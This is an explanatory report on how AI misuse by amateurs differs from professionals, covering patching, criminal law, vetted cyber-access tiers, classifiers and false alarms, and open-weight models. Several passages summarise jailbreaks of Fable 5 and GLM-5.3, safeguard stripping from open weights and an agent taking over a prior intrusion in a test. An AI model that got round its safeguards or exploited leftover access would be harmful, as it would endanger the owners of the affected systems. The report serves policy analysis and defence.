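A patch is a software update that closes a known flaw. Once a company installs it, neither a spy agency nor an amateur can exploit that flaw, so the company does not need to know who is attacking or whether they are using a hosted AI model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

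A reader of Schneier's essay used this to argue that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is right for a fully patched system. But with more attackers searching, an organisation that has missed a patch has less time before one of them notices the gap.

Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will very soon be able to. Script kiddies used to need someone more skilled to write the attack for them, even when the flaw was public. An AI agent can now write it on demand, so leaving a known flaw unpatched has become riskier.

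AI also helps to find and fix flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the two findings are compatible because those attacks used familiar weaknesses.

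Fixes protect only the people who install them, which puts amateur defenders at a disadvantage. A large company has staff who track updates, while a family may not know that its internet router needs any. Automatic updates remove the need for this knowledge. Since April 2024, UK law has also required makers of internet-connected consumer devices, such as smart doorbells, to state how long they will provide security updates. The law bans easily guessed default passwords too, which helps even device owners who have never heard of the ban.

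Patching cannot fix a flaw that defenders haven't discovered, like the one the French-speaking activist used. It also doesn't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, or repair the damage from an earlier break-in. RAND's researchers warn that agents may take over what a previous attacker left behind, as one model did in their test, so an organisation also has to clean up fully after an incident. Backups, two-step logins and someone watching for unusual activity cover some of what patches miss, and they too work against every kind of attacker.

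### Criminal law

Breaking into a computer is a crime, whether or not the attacker works in security or has a paid AI account. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, unauthorised access alone can bring up to two years in prison, and the most serious attacks can bring a life sentence. The United States has a similar law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

In the UK, unauthorised access is an offence only if the person knows they have no permission, so the law is a poor fit for accidents with AI agents. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting. If an agent then used it on someone else's network without the user realising, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that knowledge, even though the harm to the victim would be the same. Such cases are mistaken reliance more than misuse, and safeguards in the product are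 more likely than the law to prevent them.

The main difficulty with deliberate attacks is finding the attacker. Police in Britain or Japan also cannot easily arrest someone whom another government protects, so criminal law probably deters a teenager at home better than a state hacker abroad. Criminal law also gives authorities a reason to step in early. The UK National Crime Agency's Cyber Choices programme explains the law to young people at risk of committing cybercrime and points them towards legal ways to use their skills. This approach suits a curious 15-year-old better than a member of a criminal group such as ShinyHunters.

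Stolen AI access makes attackers harder to identify, even when they are amateurs. The activist who targeted European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys, so the activity appeared in the AI company's records as that of the customers who owned the keys.

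## Can AI companies tell amateurs from professionals?

A company that hosts an AI model can see how people use it but usually knows little about who they are, so AI companies mostly judge requests rather than people. The main exception is vetted access, where people must first prove something about themselves.

### From sign-up to a ban

Someone who opens an account gives an email address and, for a paid plan, a means of payment. These details show little more than that the person can pay. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to stop foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. Ordinary customers couldn't use Fable 5 again until 1 July.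 Occupation is even harder to check than nationality because passports usually don't list it.

A company also cannot assume that each account belongs to a different person. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how people copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through thousands of fake accounts.

An identity check adds a user's name, face and date of birth to what a company knows, but it does not show whether the user has any training. OpenAI does not admit anyone under 18 to its vetted cybersecurity programme, which would have excluded the teenagers arrested in Japan, but they reportedly used ordinary ChatGPT.

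Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model has only the conversation to go on, so it cannot verify that someone is a nurse or a security tester. If it accepts such claims, anyone can avoid a refusal by making one, but if it ignores them, real nurses get the same refusals as everyone else.

Classifiers, a separate layer, are smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for restricted help or when the model produces a harmful answer, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Classifiers screen content, so a virologist and a beginner who type the same request get the same result.

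Reviewing an account's conversations together can reveal more about the user than reviewing a single question. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A month of questions about coursework and exams suggests that the user is a student. This is still a guess, and the method works badly for someone who asks one worrying question and leaves.

The last step, a ban, closes an account, but the person can return with a new email address unless the company has checked their identity. The 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied may therefore have belonged to fewer than 832 people.

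### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model", as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone with a paid plan can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

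In law and medicine, professional status mainly brings extra duties. Here it brings extra capabilities, and amateurs get the more restricted version.

The restriction makes little difference to most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The gap comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A virologist would notice a much bigger difference, because the safeguards cover what they work on.

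Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming suspected flaws. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, open-source software maintainers and people who hunt for flaws for rewards. They need a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This tier includes Mythos 5.2, so some individuals can get that model too.

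Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, each for up to 75 users. A penetration testing firm must show a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a software flaw, or something similar. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

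The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now part of a product line called Daybreak, which includes Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced, authorised security assessments. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do.

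Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is signing in. They must also pass an identity check, which Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says includes a government ID. Members who don't set up the key go back to the standard level of access.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
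|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| What individuals must provide | Paid plan, government ID, possibly a selfie, and a description of their security work | Paid plan, government ID showing they are at least 18, and a hardware security key |
| What individuals get | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser limits on defensive work | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
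| Tier for offensive testing | Red Team Access, for organisations with proof of professional testing | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |

An independent researcher can therefore get further with Anthropic's strongest model than with OpenAI's. Before Astra's release, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

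GPT-6 Cyber finds exploitable flaws and helps fix them. OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

### What the vetting checks

For individuals, both companies check identity more thoroughly than occupation. An amateur, such as someone who maintains open-source software at weekends, can qualify for Defense Access. The lowest tier therefore separates people by whether they are willing to identify themselves.

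Identity checks still help prevent misuse, because a person who has shown a company their passport is much easier to find and cannot easily come back after a ban.

The tiers for offensive work come closer to a professional licence. Security testers need no state licence, so Anthropic relies on private certificates, accreditations and references, which do not always match professional status. For example, a self-employed tester with years of paying clients but no accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw would fail the requirement for two certified testers.

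Applicants also have fewer rights than a lawyer before a disciplinary board, which is close to what Van Loo feared. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, though rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it.

Vetting an applicant does not show who uses the account afterwards. OpenAI's hardware keys help because nobody can copy the login stored on them. Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Keys that expired within a week would have forced the French-speaking activist to keep stealing new ones.

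Applicants can also lie about their experience. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It also requires background checks for the two higher tiers, since a legitimate firm can employ a dishonest tester. Neither company lets approved users resell their access, but they can enforce this rule only when they detect a resale.

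The companies also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again.

### Novices and the safeguards of 2025

Most amateurs never apply for vetted access, so only the ordinary safeguards cover them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on difficult questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

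The researchers compared people who could use only the internet with people who could also use several language models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants from outside science and engineering alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one.

Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful applications.

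That figure is worrying, but it relies on what participants reported, and a novice may not notice that an answer left out something important. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which probably made them better than most amateurs at getting answers. The tasks were all on a computer, so the study does not show that anyone could carry out dangerous work in a laboratory.

As in the Oxford medical trial, the models often did better alone than people did with their help. Zhang and colleagues gave participants access through a research platform, so the study provides little evidence about controls such as identity checks and bans.

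The safeguards have changed a great deal since then. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed the block in August, but Fable still sends requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Novices trying the same tasks would probably get much less help from Fable than from an equally capable unrestricted model. How much they could still learn would depend partly on Opus 5's answers.

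Published tests of the newer safeguards mostly concern cybersecurity. Before the June suspension, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws by using a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the jailbreak had given the researchers little they could not get elsewhere.

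Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1, released in September, and the security company Gray Swan to run automated tests. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Safeguards that withstand experts should also stop most beginners, but these results don't show how often ordinary people get restricted information by rephrasing a question a few times.

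Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, researchers could directly measure how much the safeguards prevent. They could give one group of novices Fable and another Mythos, under supervision, set both groups the same biology tasks, and compare the results.

### A worked example of false alarms

Stricter classifiers also stop more honest people. Suppose 100 million people use an AI service and one in 10,000 of them is trying to misuse it. Suppose also that a screening system flags 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

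The system then flags 9,000 of the 10,000 misusers, along with 999,900 of the 99,990,000 honest users. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged people is a misuser, even though the system is right about 99% of honest users. The other two rows of the table show what happens if the company reduces its false alarms and still catches as many misusers:

| False-alarm rate | Honest users flagged | Misusers flagged | Misusers' share of everyone flagged |
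|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,900 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.15% | 149,985 | 9,000 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 9,000 | 47% |

The second row assumes an 85% cut in false alarms, about as large as the drop in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August. Even then, the system flags almost 17 honest people for every misuser.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. An honest user whose question goes to a slightly weaker model loses little, but banning everyone in the first row would ban 111 honest people for every misuser. Companies therefore have good reason to use classifiers to redirect requests and to require stronger evidence for a ban.

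Human review would help, but it is expensive. At five minutes per person, checking everyone in the first row would take about 84,000 hours. A company would need roughly 500 full-time reviewers to do this every month.

A second automated check is cheaper, but its mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the first check's. A toxicology student whose single question looks suspicious will probably look suspicious over a whole month too. If the mistakes were independent and the error rates were the same, 8,100 misusers and 9,999 honest users would remain flagged.

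It also matters whether the 1% applies to people or to requests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, false alarms fall mostly on people who work in or study a restricted subject.

Vetted access can improve the figures for everyone else. If half the honest people the system flags were verified professionals, exempting them would halve the false alarms. The number of misusers who escape detection would not rise unless some had passed the vetting.

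### Blocked questions, stored conversations and excluded researchers

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms. Its classifiers have what it calls a safety margin, so they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they block requests in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all subjects and doesn't show how often biology students were blocked. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes some users' sessions stopping partway through a task.

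The company replied that a broad block let it release the model while it worked on a more precise block, and that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That is a fair answer for the many people who wanted help with code or spreadsheets, but biology students still had to wait for the more precise block.

Anthropic has since reduced the problem. The August change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly on health and educational questions. In September, it said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write code to exploit them.

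Before August, people who asked Fable about their symptoms or laboratory results often got an answer from Opus 5, a weaker model. If Opus 5 makes more medical mistakes, a safeguard against misuse can lead more people to rely on wrong answers. How much this mattered is unclear, because Opus 5 is still a strong model.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Large customers will be able to keep their conversations on infrastructure they control, where automated checks can still run. Until that system is ready, eligible large customers can use Fable with no data retention. Individual subscribers don't have that option, so Anthropic stores their conversations, such as an amateur's questions about an illness, for 30 days.

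The consultancy Forrester sees a further risk in the 30 days. Its *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that they match a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and concludes that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". The match is weak evidence for this, because the order concerns models rather than customers' conversations. Stored conversations can still leak, though, and a court can order a company to hand them over.

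Vetting can be quick for people who qualify. In a post by AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic's programme that afternoon. The researcher was an early applicant with a record of security work, so others may find it harder to get approved.

Biologists waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to Opus models for now, and its programme for life scientists was at first open only to selected US organisations, by invitation, according to R&D World. The programme now accepts applications.

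Anthropic has also put $35 million in credits into a fund for organisations that find and fix flaws in open-source software, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The fund should make this software safer for hobbyists who use it, but doesn't give them the restricted capabilities.

Students lose the most from these rules. A 17-year-old who wants to learn security testing legally is too young for Daybreak Blue, and an adult student may have no security work to describe to Anthropic. People in regions where OpenAI does not offer Daybreak cannot join it, whatever their qualifications. All of them can still use the standard models for most exercises, or download an open-weight model and run it without showing ID.

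## Which controls remain once a model can be downloaded?

Most of the controls AI companies apply depend on the model running on a server they can monitor. Once people run a model on their own computers, the developer cannot close their accounts or review their conversations, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so a model that turns out to be dangerous stays in circulation.

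Mistaken reliance becomes harder to fix too. If a company learns that its hosted chatbot plays down chest pain, it can correct the chatbot for everyone at once. A copy downloaded two years ago will keep giving the old answer until its owner replaces it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this permanence as a benefit of open models, because nobody can change or withdraw a model that a business has built on.

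Some users remain subject to controls after a model's weights are published. DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, also sell access to them on servers, where the host can close accounts. Running a leading model at home is also difficult. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo as the best US open-weight model in early December. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each, while a top home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Amateurs who want to run such a model privately have to rent computers from a cloud company or buy very expensive ones. Most will settle for a much smaller and weaker model.

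### How much misuse involves downloaded models?

The security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for copies of Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine, that outsiders could reach. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet, often perhaps without realising. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

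The total of 175,000 includes every host that appeared at any time, and 36% of them appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced nearly 76% of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 21,100 hosts in a single day's snapshot in 2025, so the number reachable at any moment is probably closer to 20,000 than to 175,000.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" set-up. The true number is higher because SentinelLABS could read the set-up only on hosts that exposed it.

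These findings don't measure misuse, because a novelist may have a legitimate use for an uncensored model, and the survey would miss a careful criminal who keeps the machine closed to outsiders. The survey is better evidence that amateurs can become victims. A stranger can use an exposed machine to write spam at its owner's expense, and because nearly half of the hosts could operate other software, an intruder might also reach the owner's files.

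Child-protection bodies have more direct evidence of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Its analysts describe open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice". They have seen offenders warn each other that using cloud-based models might make them traceable, and some forums ban members who try to use such models. Monitoring by hosts therefore seems to deter these offenders from using hosted models, but many use open ones instead.

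The analysts base the phrase "tool of choice" on what they see in their work, including on offenders' forums, and give no count of images by model. Those forums attract people who try hard to avoid detection. A schoolboy who uses a phone app to make a sexual image of a classmate may never visit one. More than 80% of the people arrested in South Korea's 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes were teenagers, but the IWF does not report which models their tools used.

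The Internet Watch Foundation found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year, but cautions that the total depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. AI material remains a relatively small part of the abuse imagery the foundation handles.

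Britain's NCSC mentioned cheap open models when explaining why cyberattacks had become cheaper. Investigators sometimes name the model used in an attack. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks using an open-source attack tool and a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). But DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the attacker may not have run the model privately.

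Offenders clearly use open-weight models, and those who make child abuse imagery probably prefer them, but nobody can calculate what share of all AI-related harm these models account for. Comparing Anthropic's 832 banned accounts with the few attacks known to involve open-weight models would make use of these models look rare even if it were common.

GLM-5.3, a recent model from Zhipu, can build complete attacks on software without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models tested. The paper was published through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model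 so far.

The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that if open weights were enough to cause a disaster, there should already have been signs of one. Over a month after the release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April, had leaked. A burst of critical software flaws in October made him reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends the argument but is nervous about it, and accepts that "fine" may understate the expense and hard work ahead.

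Lambert also describes an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. The NCSC says the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, around when GLM-5.3 appeared. But it also points to illegally resold access to hosted models, so the timing does not show how much the open weights contributed.

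### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however it counted. Meta, Alibaba and Google made them, so decisions these three companies make before release affect most of the private machines in the survey.

One such decision is what to train on. A model that never learned about a dangerous subject has much less for anyone to uncover than one that refuses to discuss it but may still contain the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They first filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for some of the models, which added less than 1% to the computing needed.

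The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing protections added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This gap probably helps experts more than amateurs, because a novice must first find the right text and recognise that it is right.

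These models are far smaller than Ergo, and a much larger model might infer some of what its developers removed. But the method is practical for commercial developers. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, it also trained a copy for misuse in biology and cybersecurity and found that the copy still performed worse than o3, a hosted model it already offered. This kind of test suits open weights because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards.

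Filtering training data works less well for skills than for facts. Attacking software takes the same knowledge as repairing it, so a model trained without that knowledge would be bad at programming. Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, as the Internet Watch Foundation explains, so removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough to stop a model from producing new ones.

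Filtering may also lead more users to rely on wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but answering a parent whose child has swallowed something toxic takes knowledge closely related to what a filter against poisons would remove. On a home computer, there is no stronger hosted model to take over when the local one lacks that knowledge.

### How many months does holding back the weights buy?

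A company that keeps its model's weights private controls access to the model's capabilities only until an open model catches up. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. According to Fasano and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.3 arrived within five months with strong capabilities of the same kind.

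To measure the delay for general ability, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to when the weights of an open model with the same score came out. People waited 64 days for open weights at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, until those of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the best open model then was at a level that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier.

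Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months for two open models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with hosted models on an index from Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

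| Estimate | What it compares | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open model | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

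Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. An open model that took 64 days to match its general ability would appear around 12 January 2027. With Ergo's delay of 175 days, the date would be 3 May. In cybersecurity, a delay of six to seven months would last until May or June. Amateurs limited to a home computer would wait longer, because most of the open models in these comparisons are too large to run on one.

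Defenders cannot use all of that time. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If users then take another 30 days to install the update, protection arrives 120 days after the discovery:

spare time = lag − time to fix − time to install

With a six-month lag (about 180 days), defenders have 60 days to find flaws and still get the fixes installed before an open model can find the same ones. With a 64-day lag, even a flaw found on the first day stays open for eight weeks after an open model can find it (64 − 90 − 30 = −56). Installing fixes a day sooner therefore helps as much as lengthening the lag by a day.

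It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But in Raschka's comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. AI companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and defenders who get access to those models gain extra time.

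The delay of five or six months before open models catch up is long enough to fix many flaws, though it is not a permanent barrier. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far when it argued in June that open models had closed the gap.

Developers of open models can also delay releasing the weights. When AISI published its tests, Kimi K3's weights were not due until the end of July. Developers who host a model before releasing its weights can see how people misuse it while they can still withdraw it. After the release, they can only decide whether to publish their next model.

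### Sharing sites, card companies and cloud providers

Most people find a model through a website, and websites can refuse to host it. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image-generation models, lost its card processor in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that users could then no longer buy the site's currency by card or start memberships. That month the site banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced "temporary" restrictions for the same reason.

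Users responded to Civitai's ban by saving the banned models and uploading them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing AI models. The ban did nothing about copies people already had. It probably discouraged some casual users, who now had to find out where the models had gone, but nobody has measured how many.

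Illegal model files spread without any public site. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one dark-web forum offering 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. A sharing site's rules can make such files harder for a curious amateur to come across, but they do not affect a closed group whose members trade files directly.

Card companies are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, but they have no power over people who give models away or sellers who don't take cards. The IWF quotes a seller of abuse videos who accepted only cryptocurrency. Card companies are also private firms that a site's users never chose and cannot appeal to. A card company worried about its reputation may force a site to remove lawful adult material along with the abuse.

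Cloud companies are better placed to control the largest models, which need more computing power than most amateurs own. They can shut down a rented machine or cancel a customer's access when someone reports an attack. Inspecting everything customers run would be much harder to justify, since hospitals and law firms keep confidential records on the same kind of machine. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, the largest cloud companies' networks held 32% of the exposed hosts, and telecom and home networks another 32%. Cloud companies have no contract with someone who runs a model on their own computer at home, and cannot switch that computer off.

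### What the law requires of open models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and details of its design and use, is exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two. The exemption makes little difference to safety, because paperwork for regulators and business customers would hardly stop an amateur from misusing the model.

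The exemption covers only licences that let anyone use, change and share the model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Models with such conditions may not qualify, even though anyone can download them.

The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the provider can contest this. The provider must test the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

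A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per active parameter for each token. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 55 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

For an open model, the provider has to do most of this work before release, because afterwards it cannot repair the copies and will rarely hear about incidents. The rules therefore mainly give providers a reason to filter and test a model first, and to hold it back if the results are bad. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a developer with no business in Europe, and Europeans could still download the model.

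Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider, with duties that cover only the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used for the original training. Amateurs will fall far below it. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. Suppose someone spends $3,000 on rented chips that cost $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. That buys 1,500 hours and about 2 × 10²¹ calculations. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is more than 1,500 times higher. If the person uses the altered model privately, the personal-use exclusion removes the deployer's duties as well.

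The threshold makes sense because a student who adapts a model to medical Latin should not need a compliance department. But it is based on the amount of computing used, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

Criminal law can target a harmful model, whatever it cost to make. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. When the Internet Watch Foundation published its 2026 report, it expected the bill to become law within weeks. At that time, EU negotiators were considering a similar offence, and no US federal law explicitly banned such models. A possession offence applies equally to amateurs and lets police act before anyone makes an image. But police still have to find the file, which may be on a computer that never connects to a hosting site.

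### The case for openness, and a warning from Congress

When people run a model on their own computer, no conversation is left on a company's server. This privacy protects offenders, but it also protects someone asking about an embarrassing illness. That person benefits from the privacy even if the local model is less accurate, though acting on its answers is then riskier.

Researchers also need weights for work that hosted access does not allow. AISI, which warns about the misuse of open models, relies on them for some of its own safety research. Mozilla cites users whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. These users would lose a useful tool if developers published no weights, and most of them pose no risk.

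Open models are often cheaper too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, so these costs are not for equal results. But low prices mean that a small firm or a volunteer who could not get vetted access to a better model can afford such testing. They also help attackers, who can pick the easiest of many targets, while a small firm has to protect everything it owns.

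In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, during a seven-month investigation. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

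The chairs accept that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American ones. They worry that firms will come to depend on the models, and that removing them would be as slow and expensive as removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, which required Congress to fund a $5 billion programme. A renamed copy of a model inside another product is harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The chairs also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities through fake accounts.

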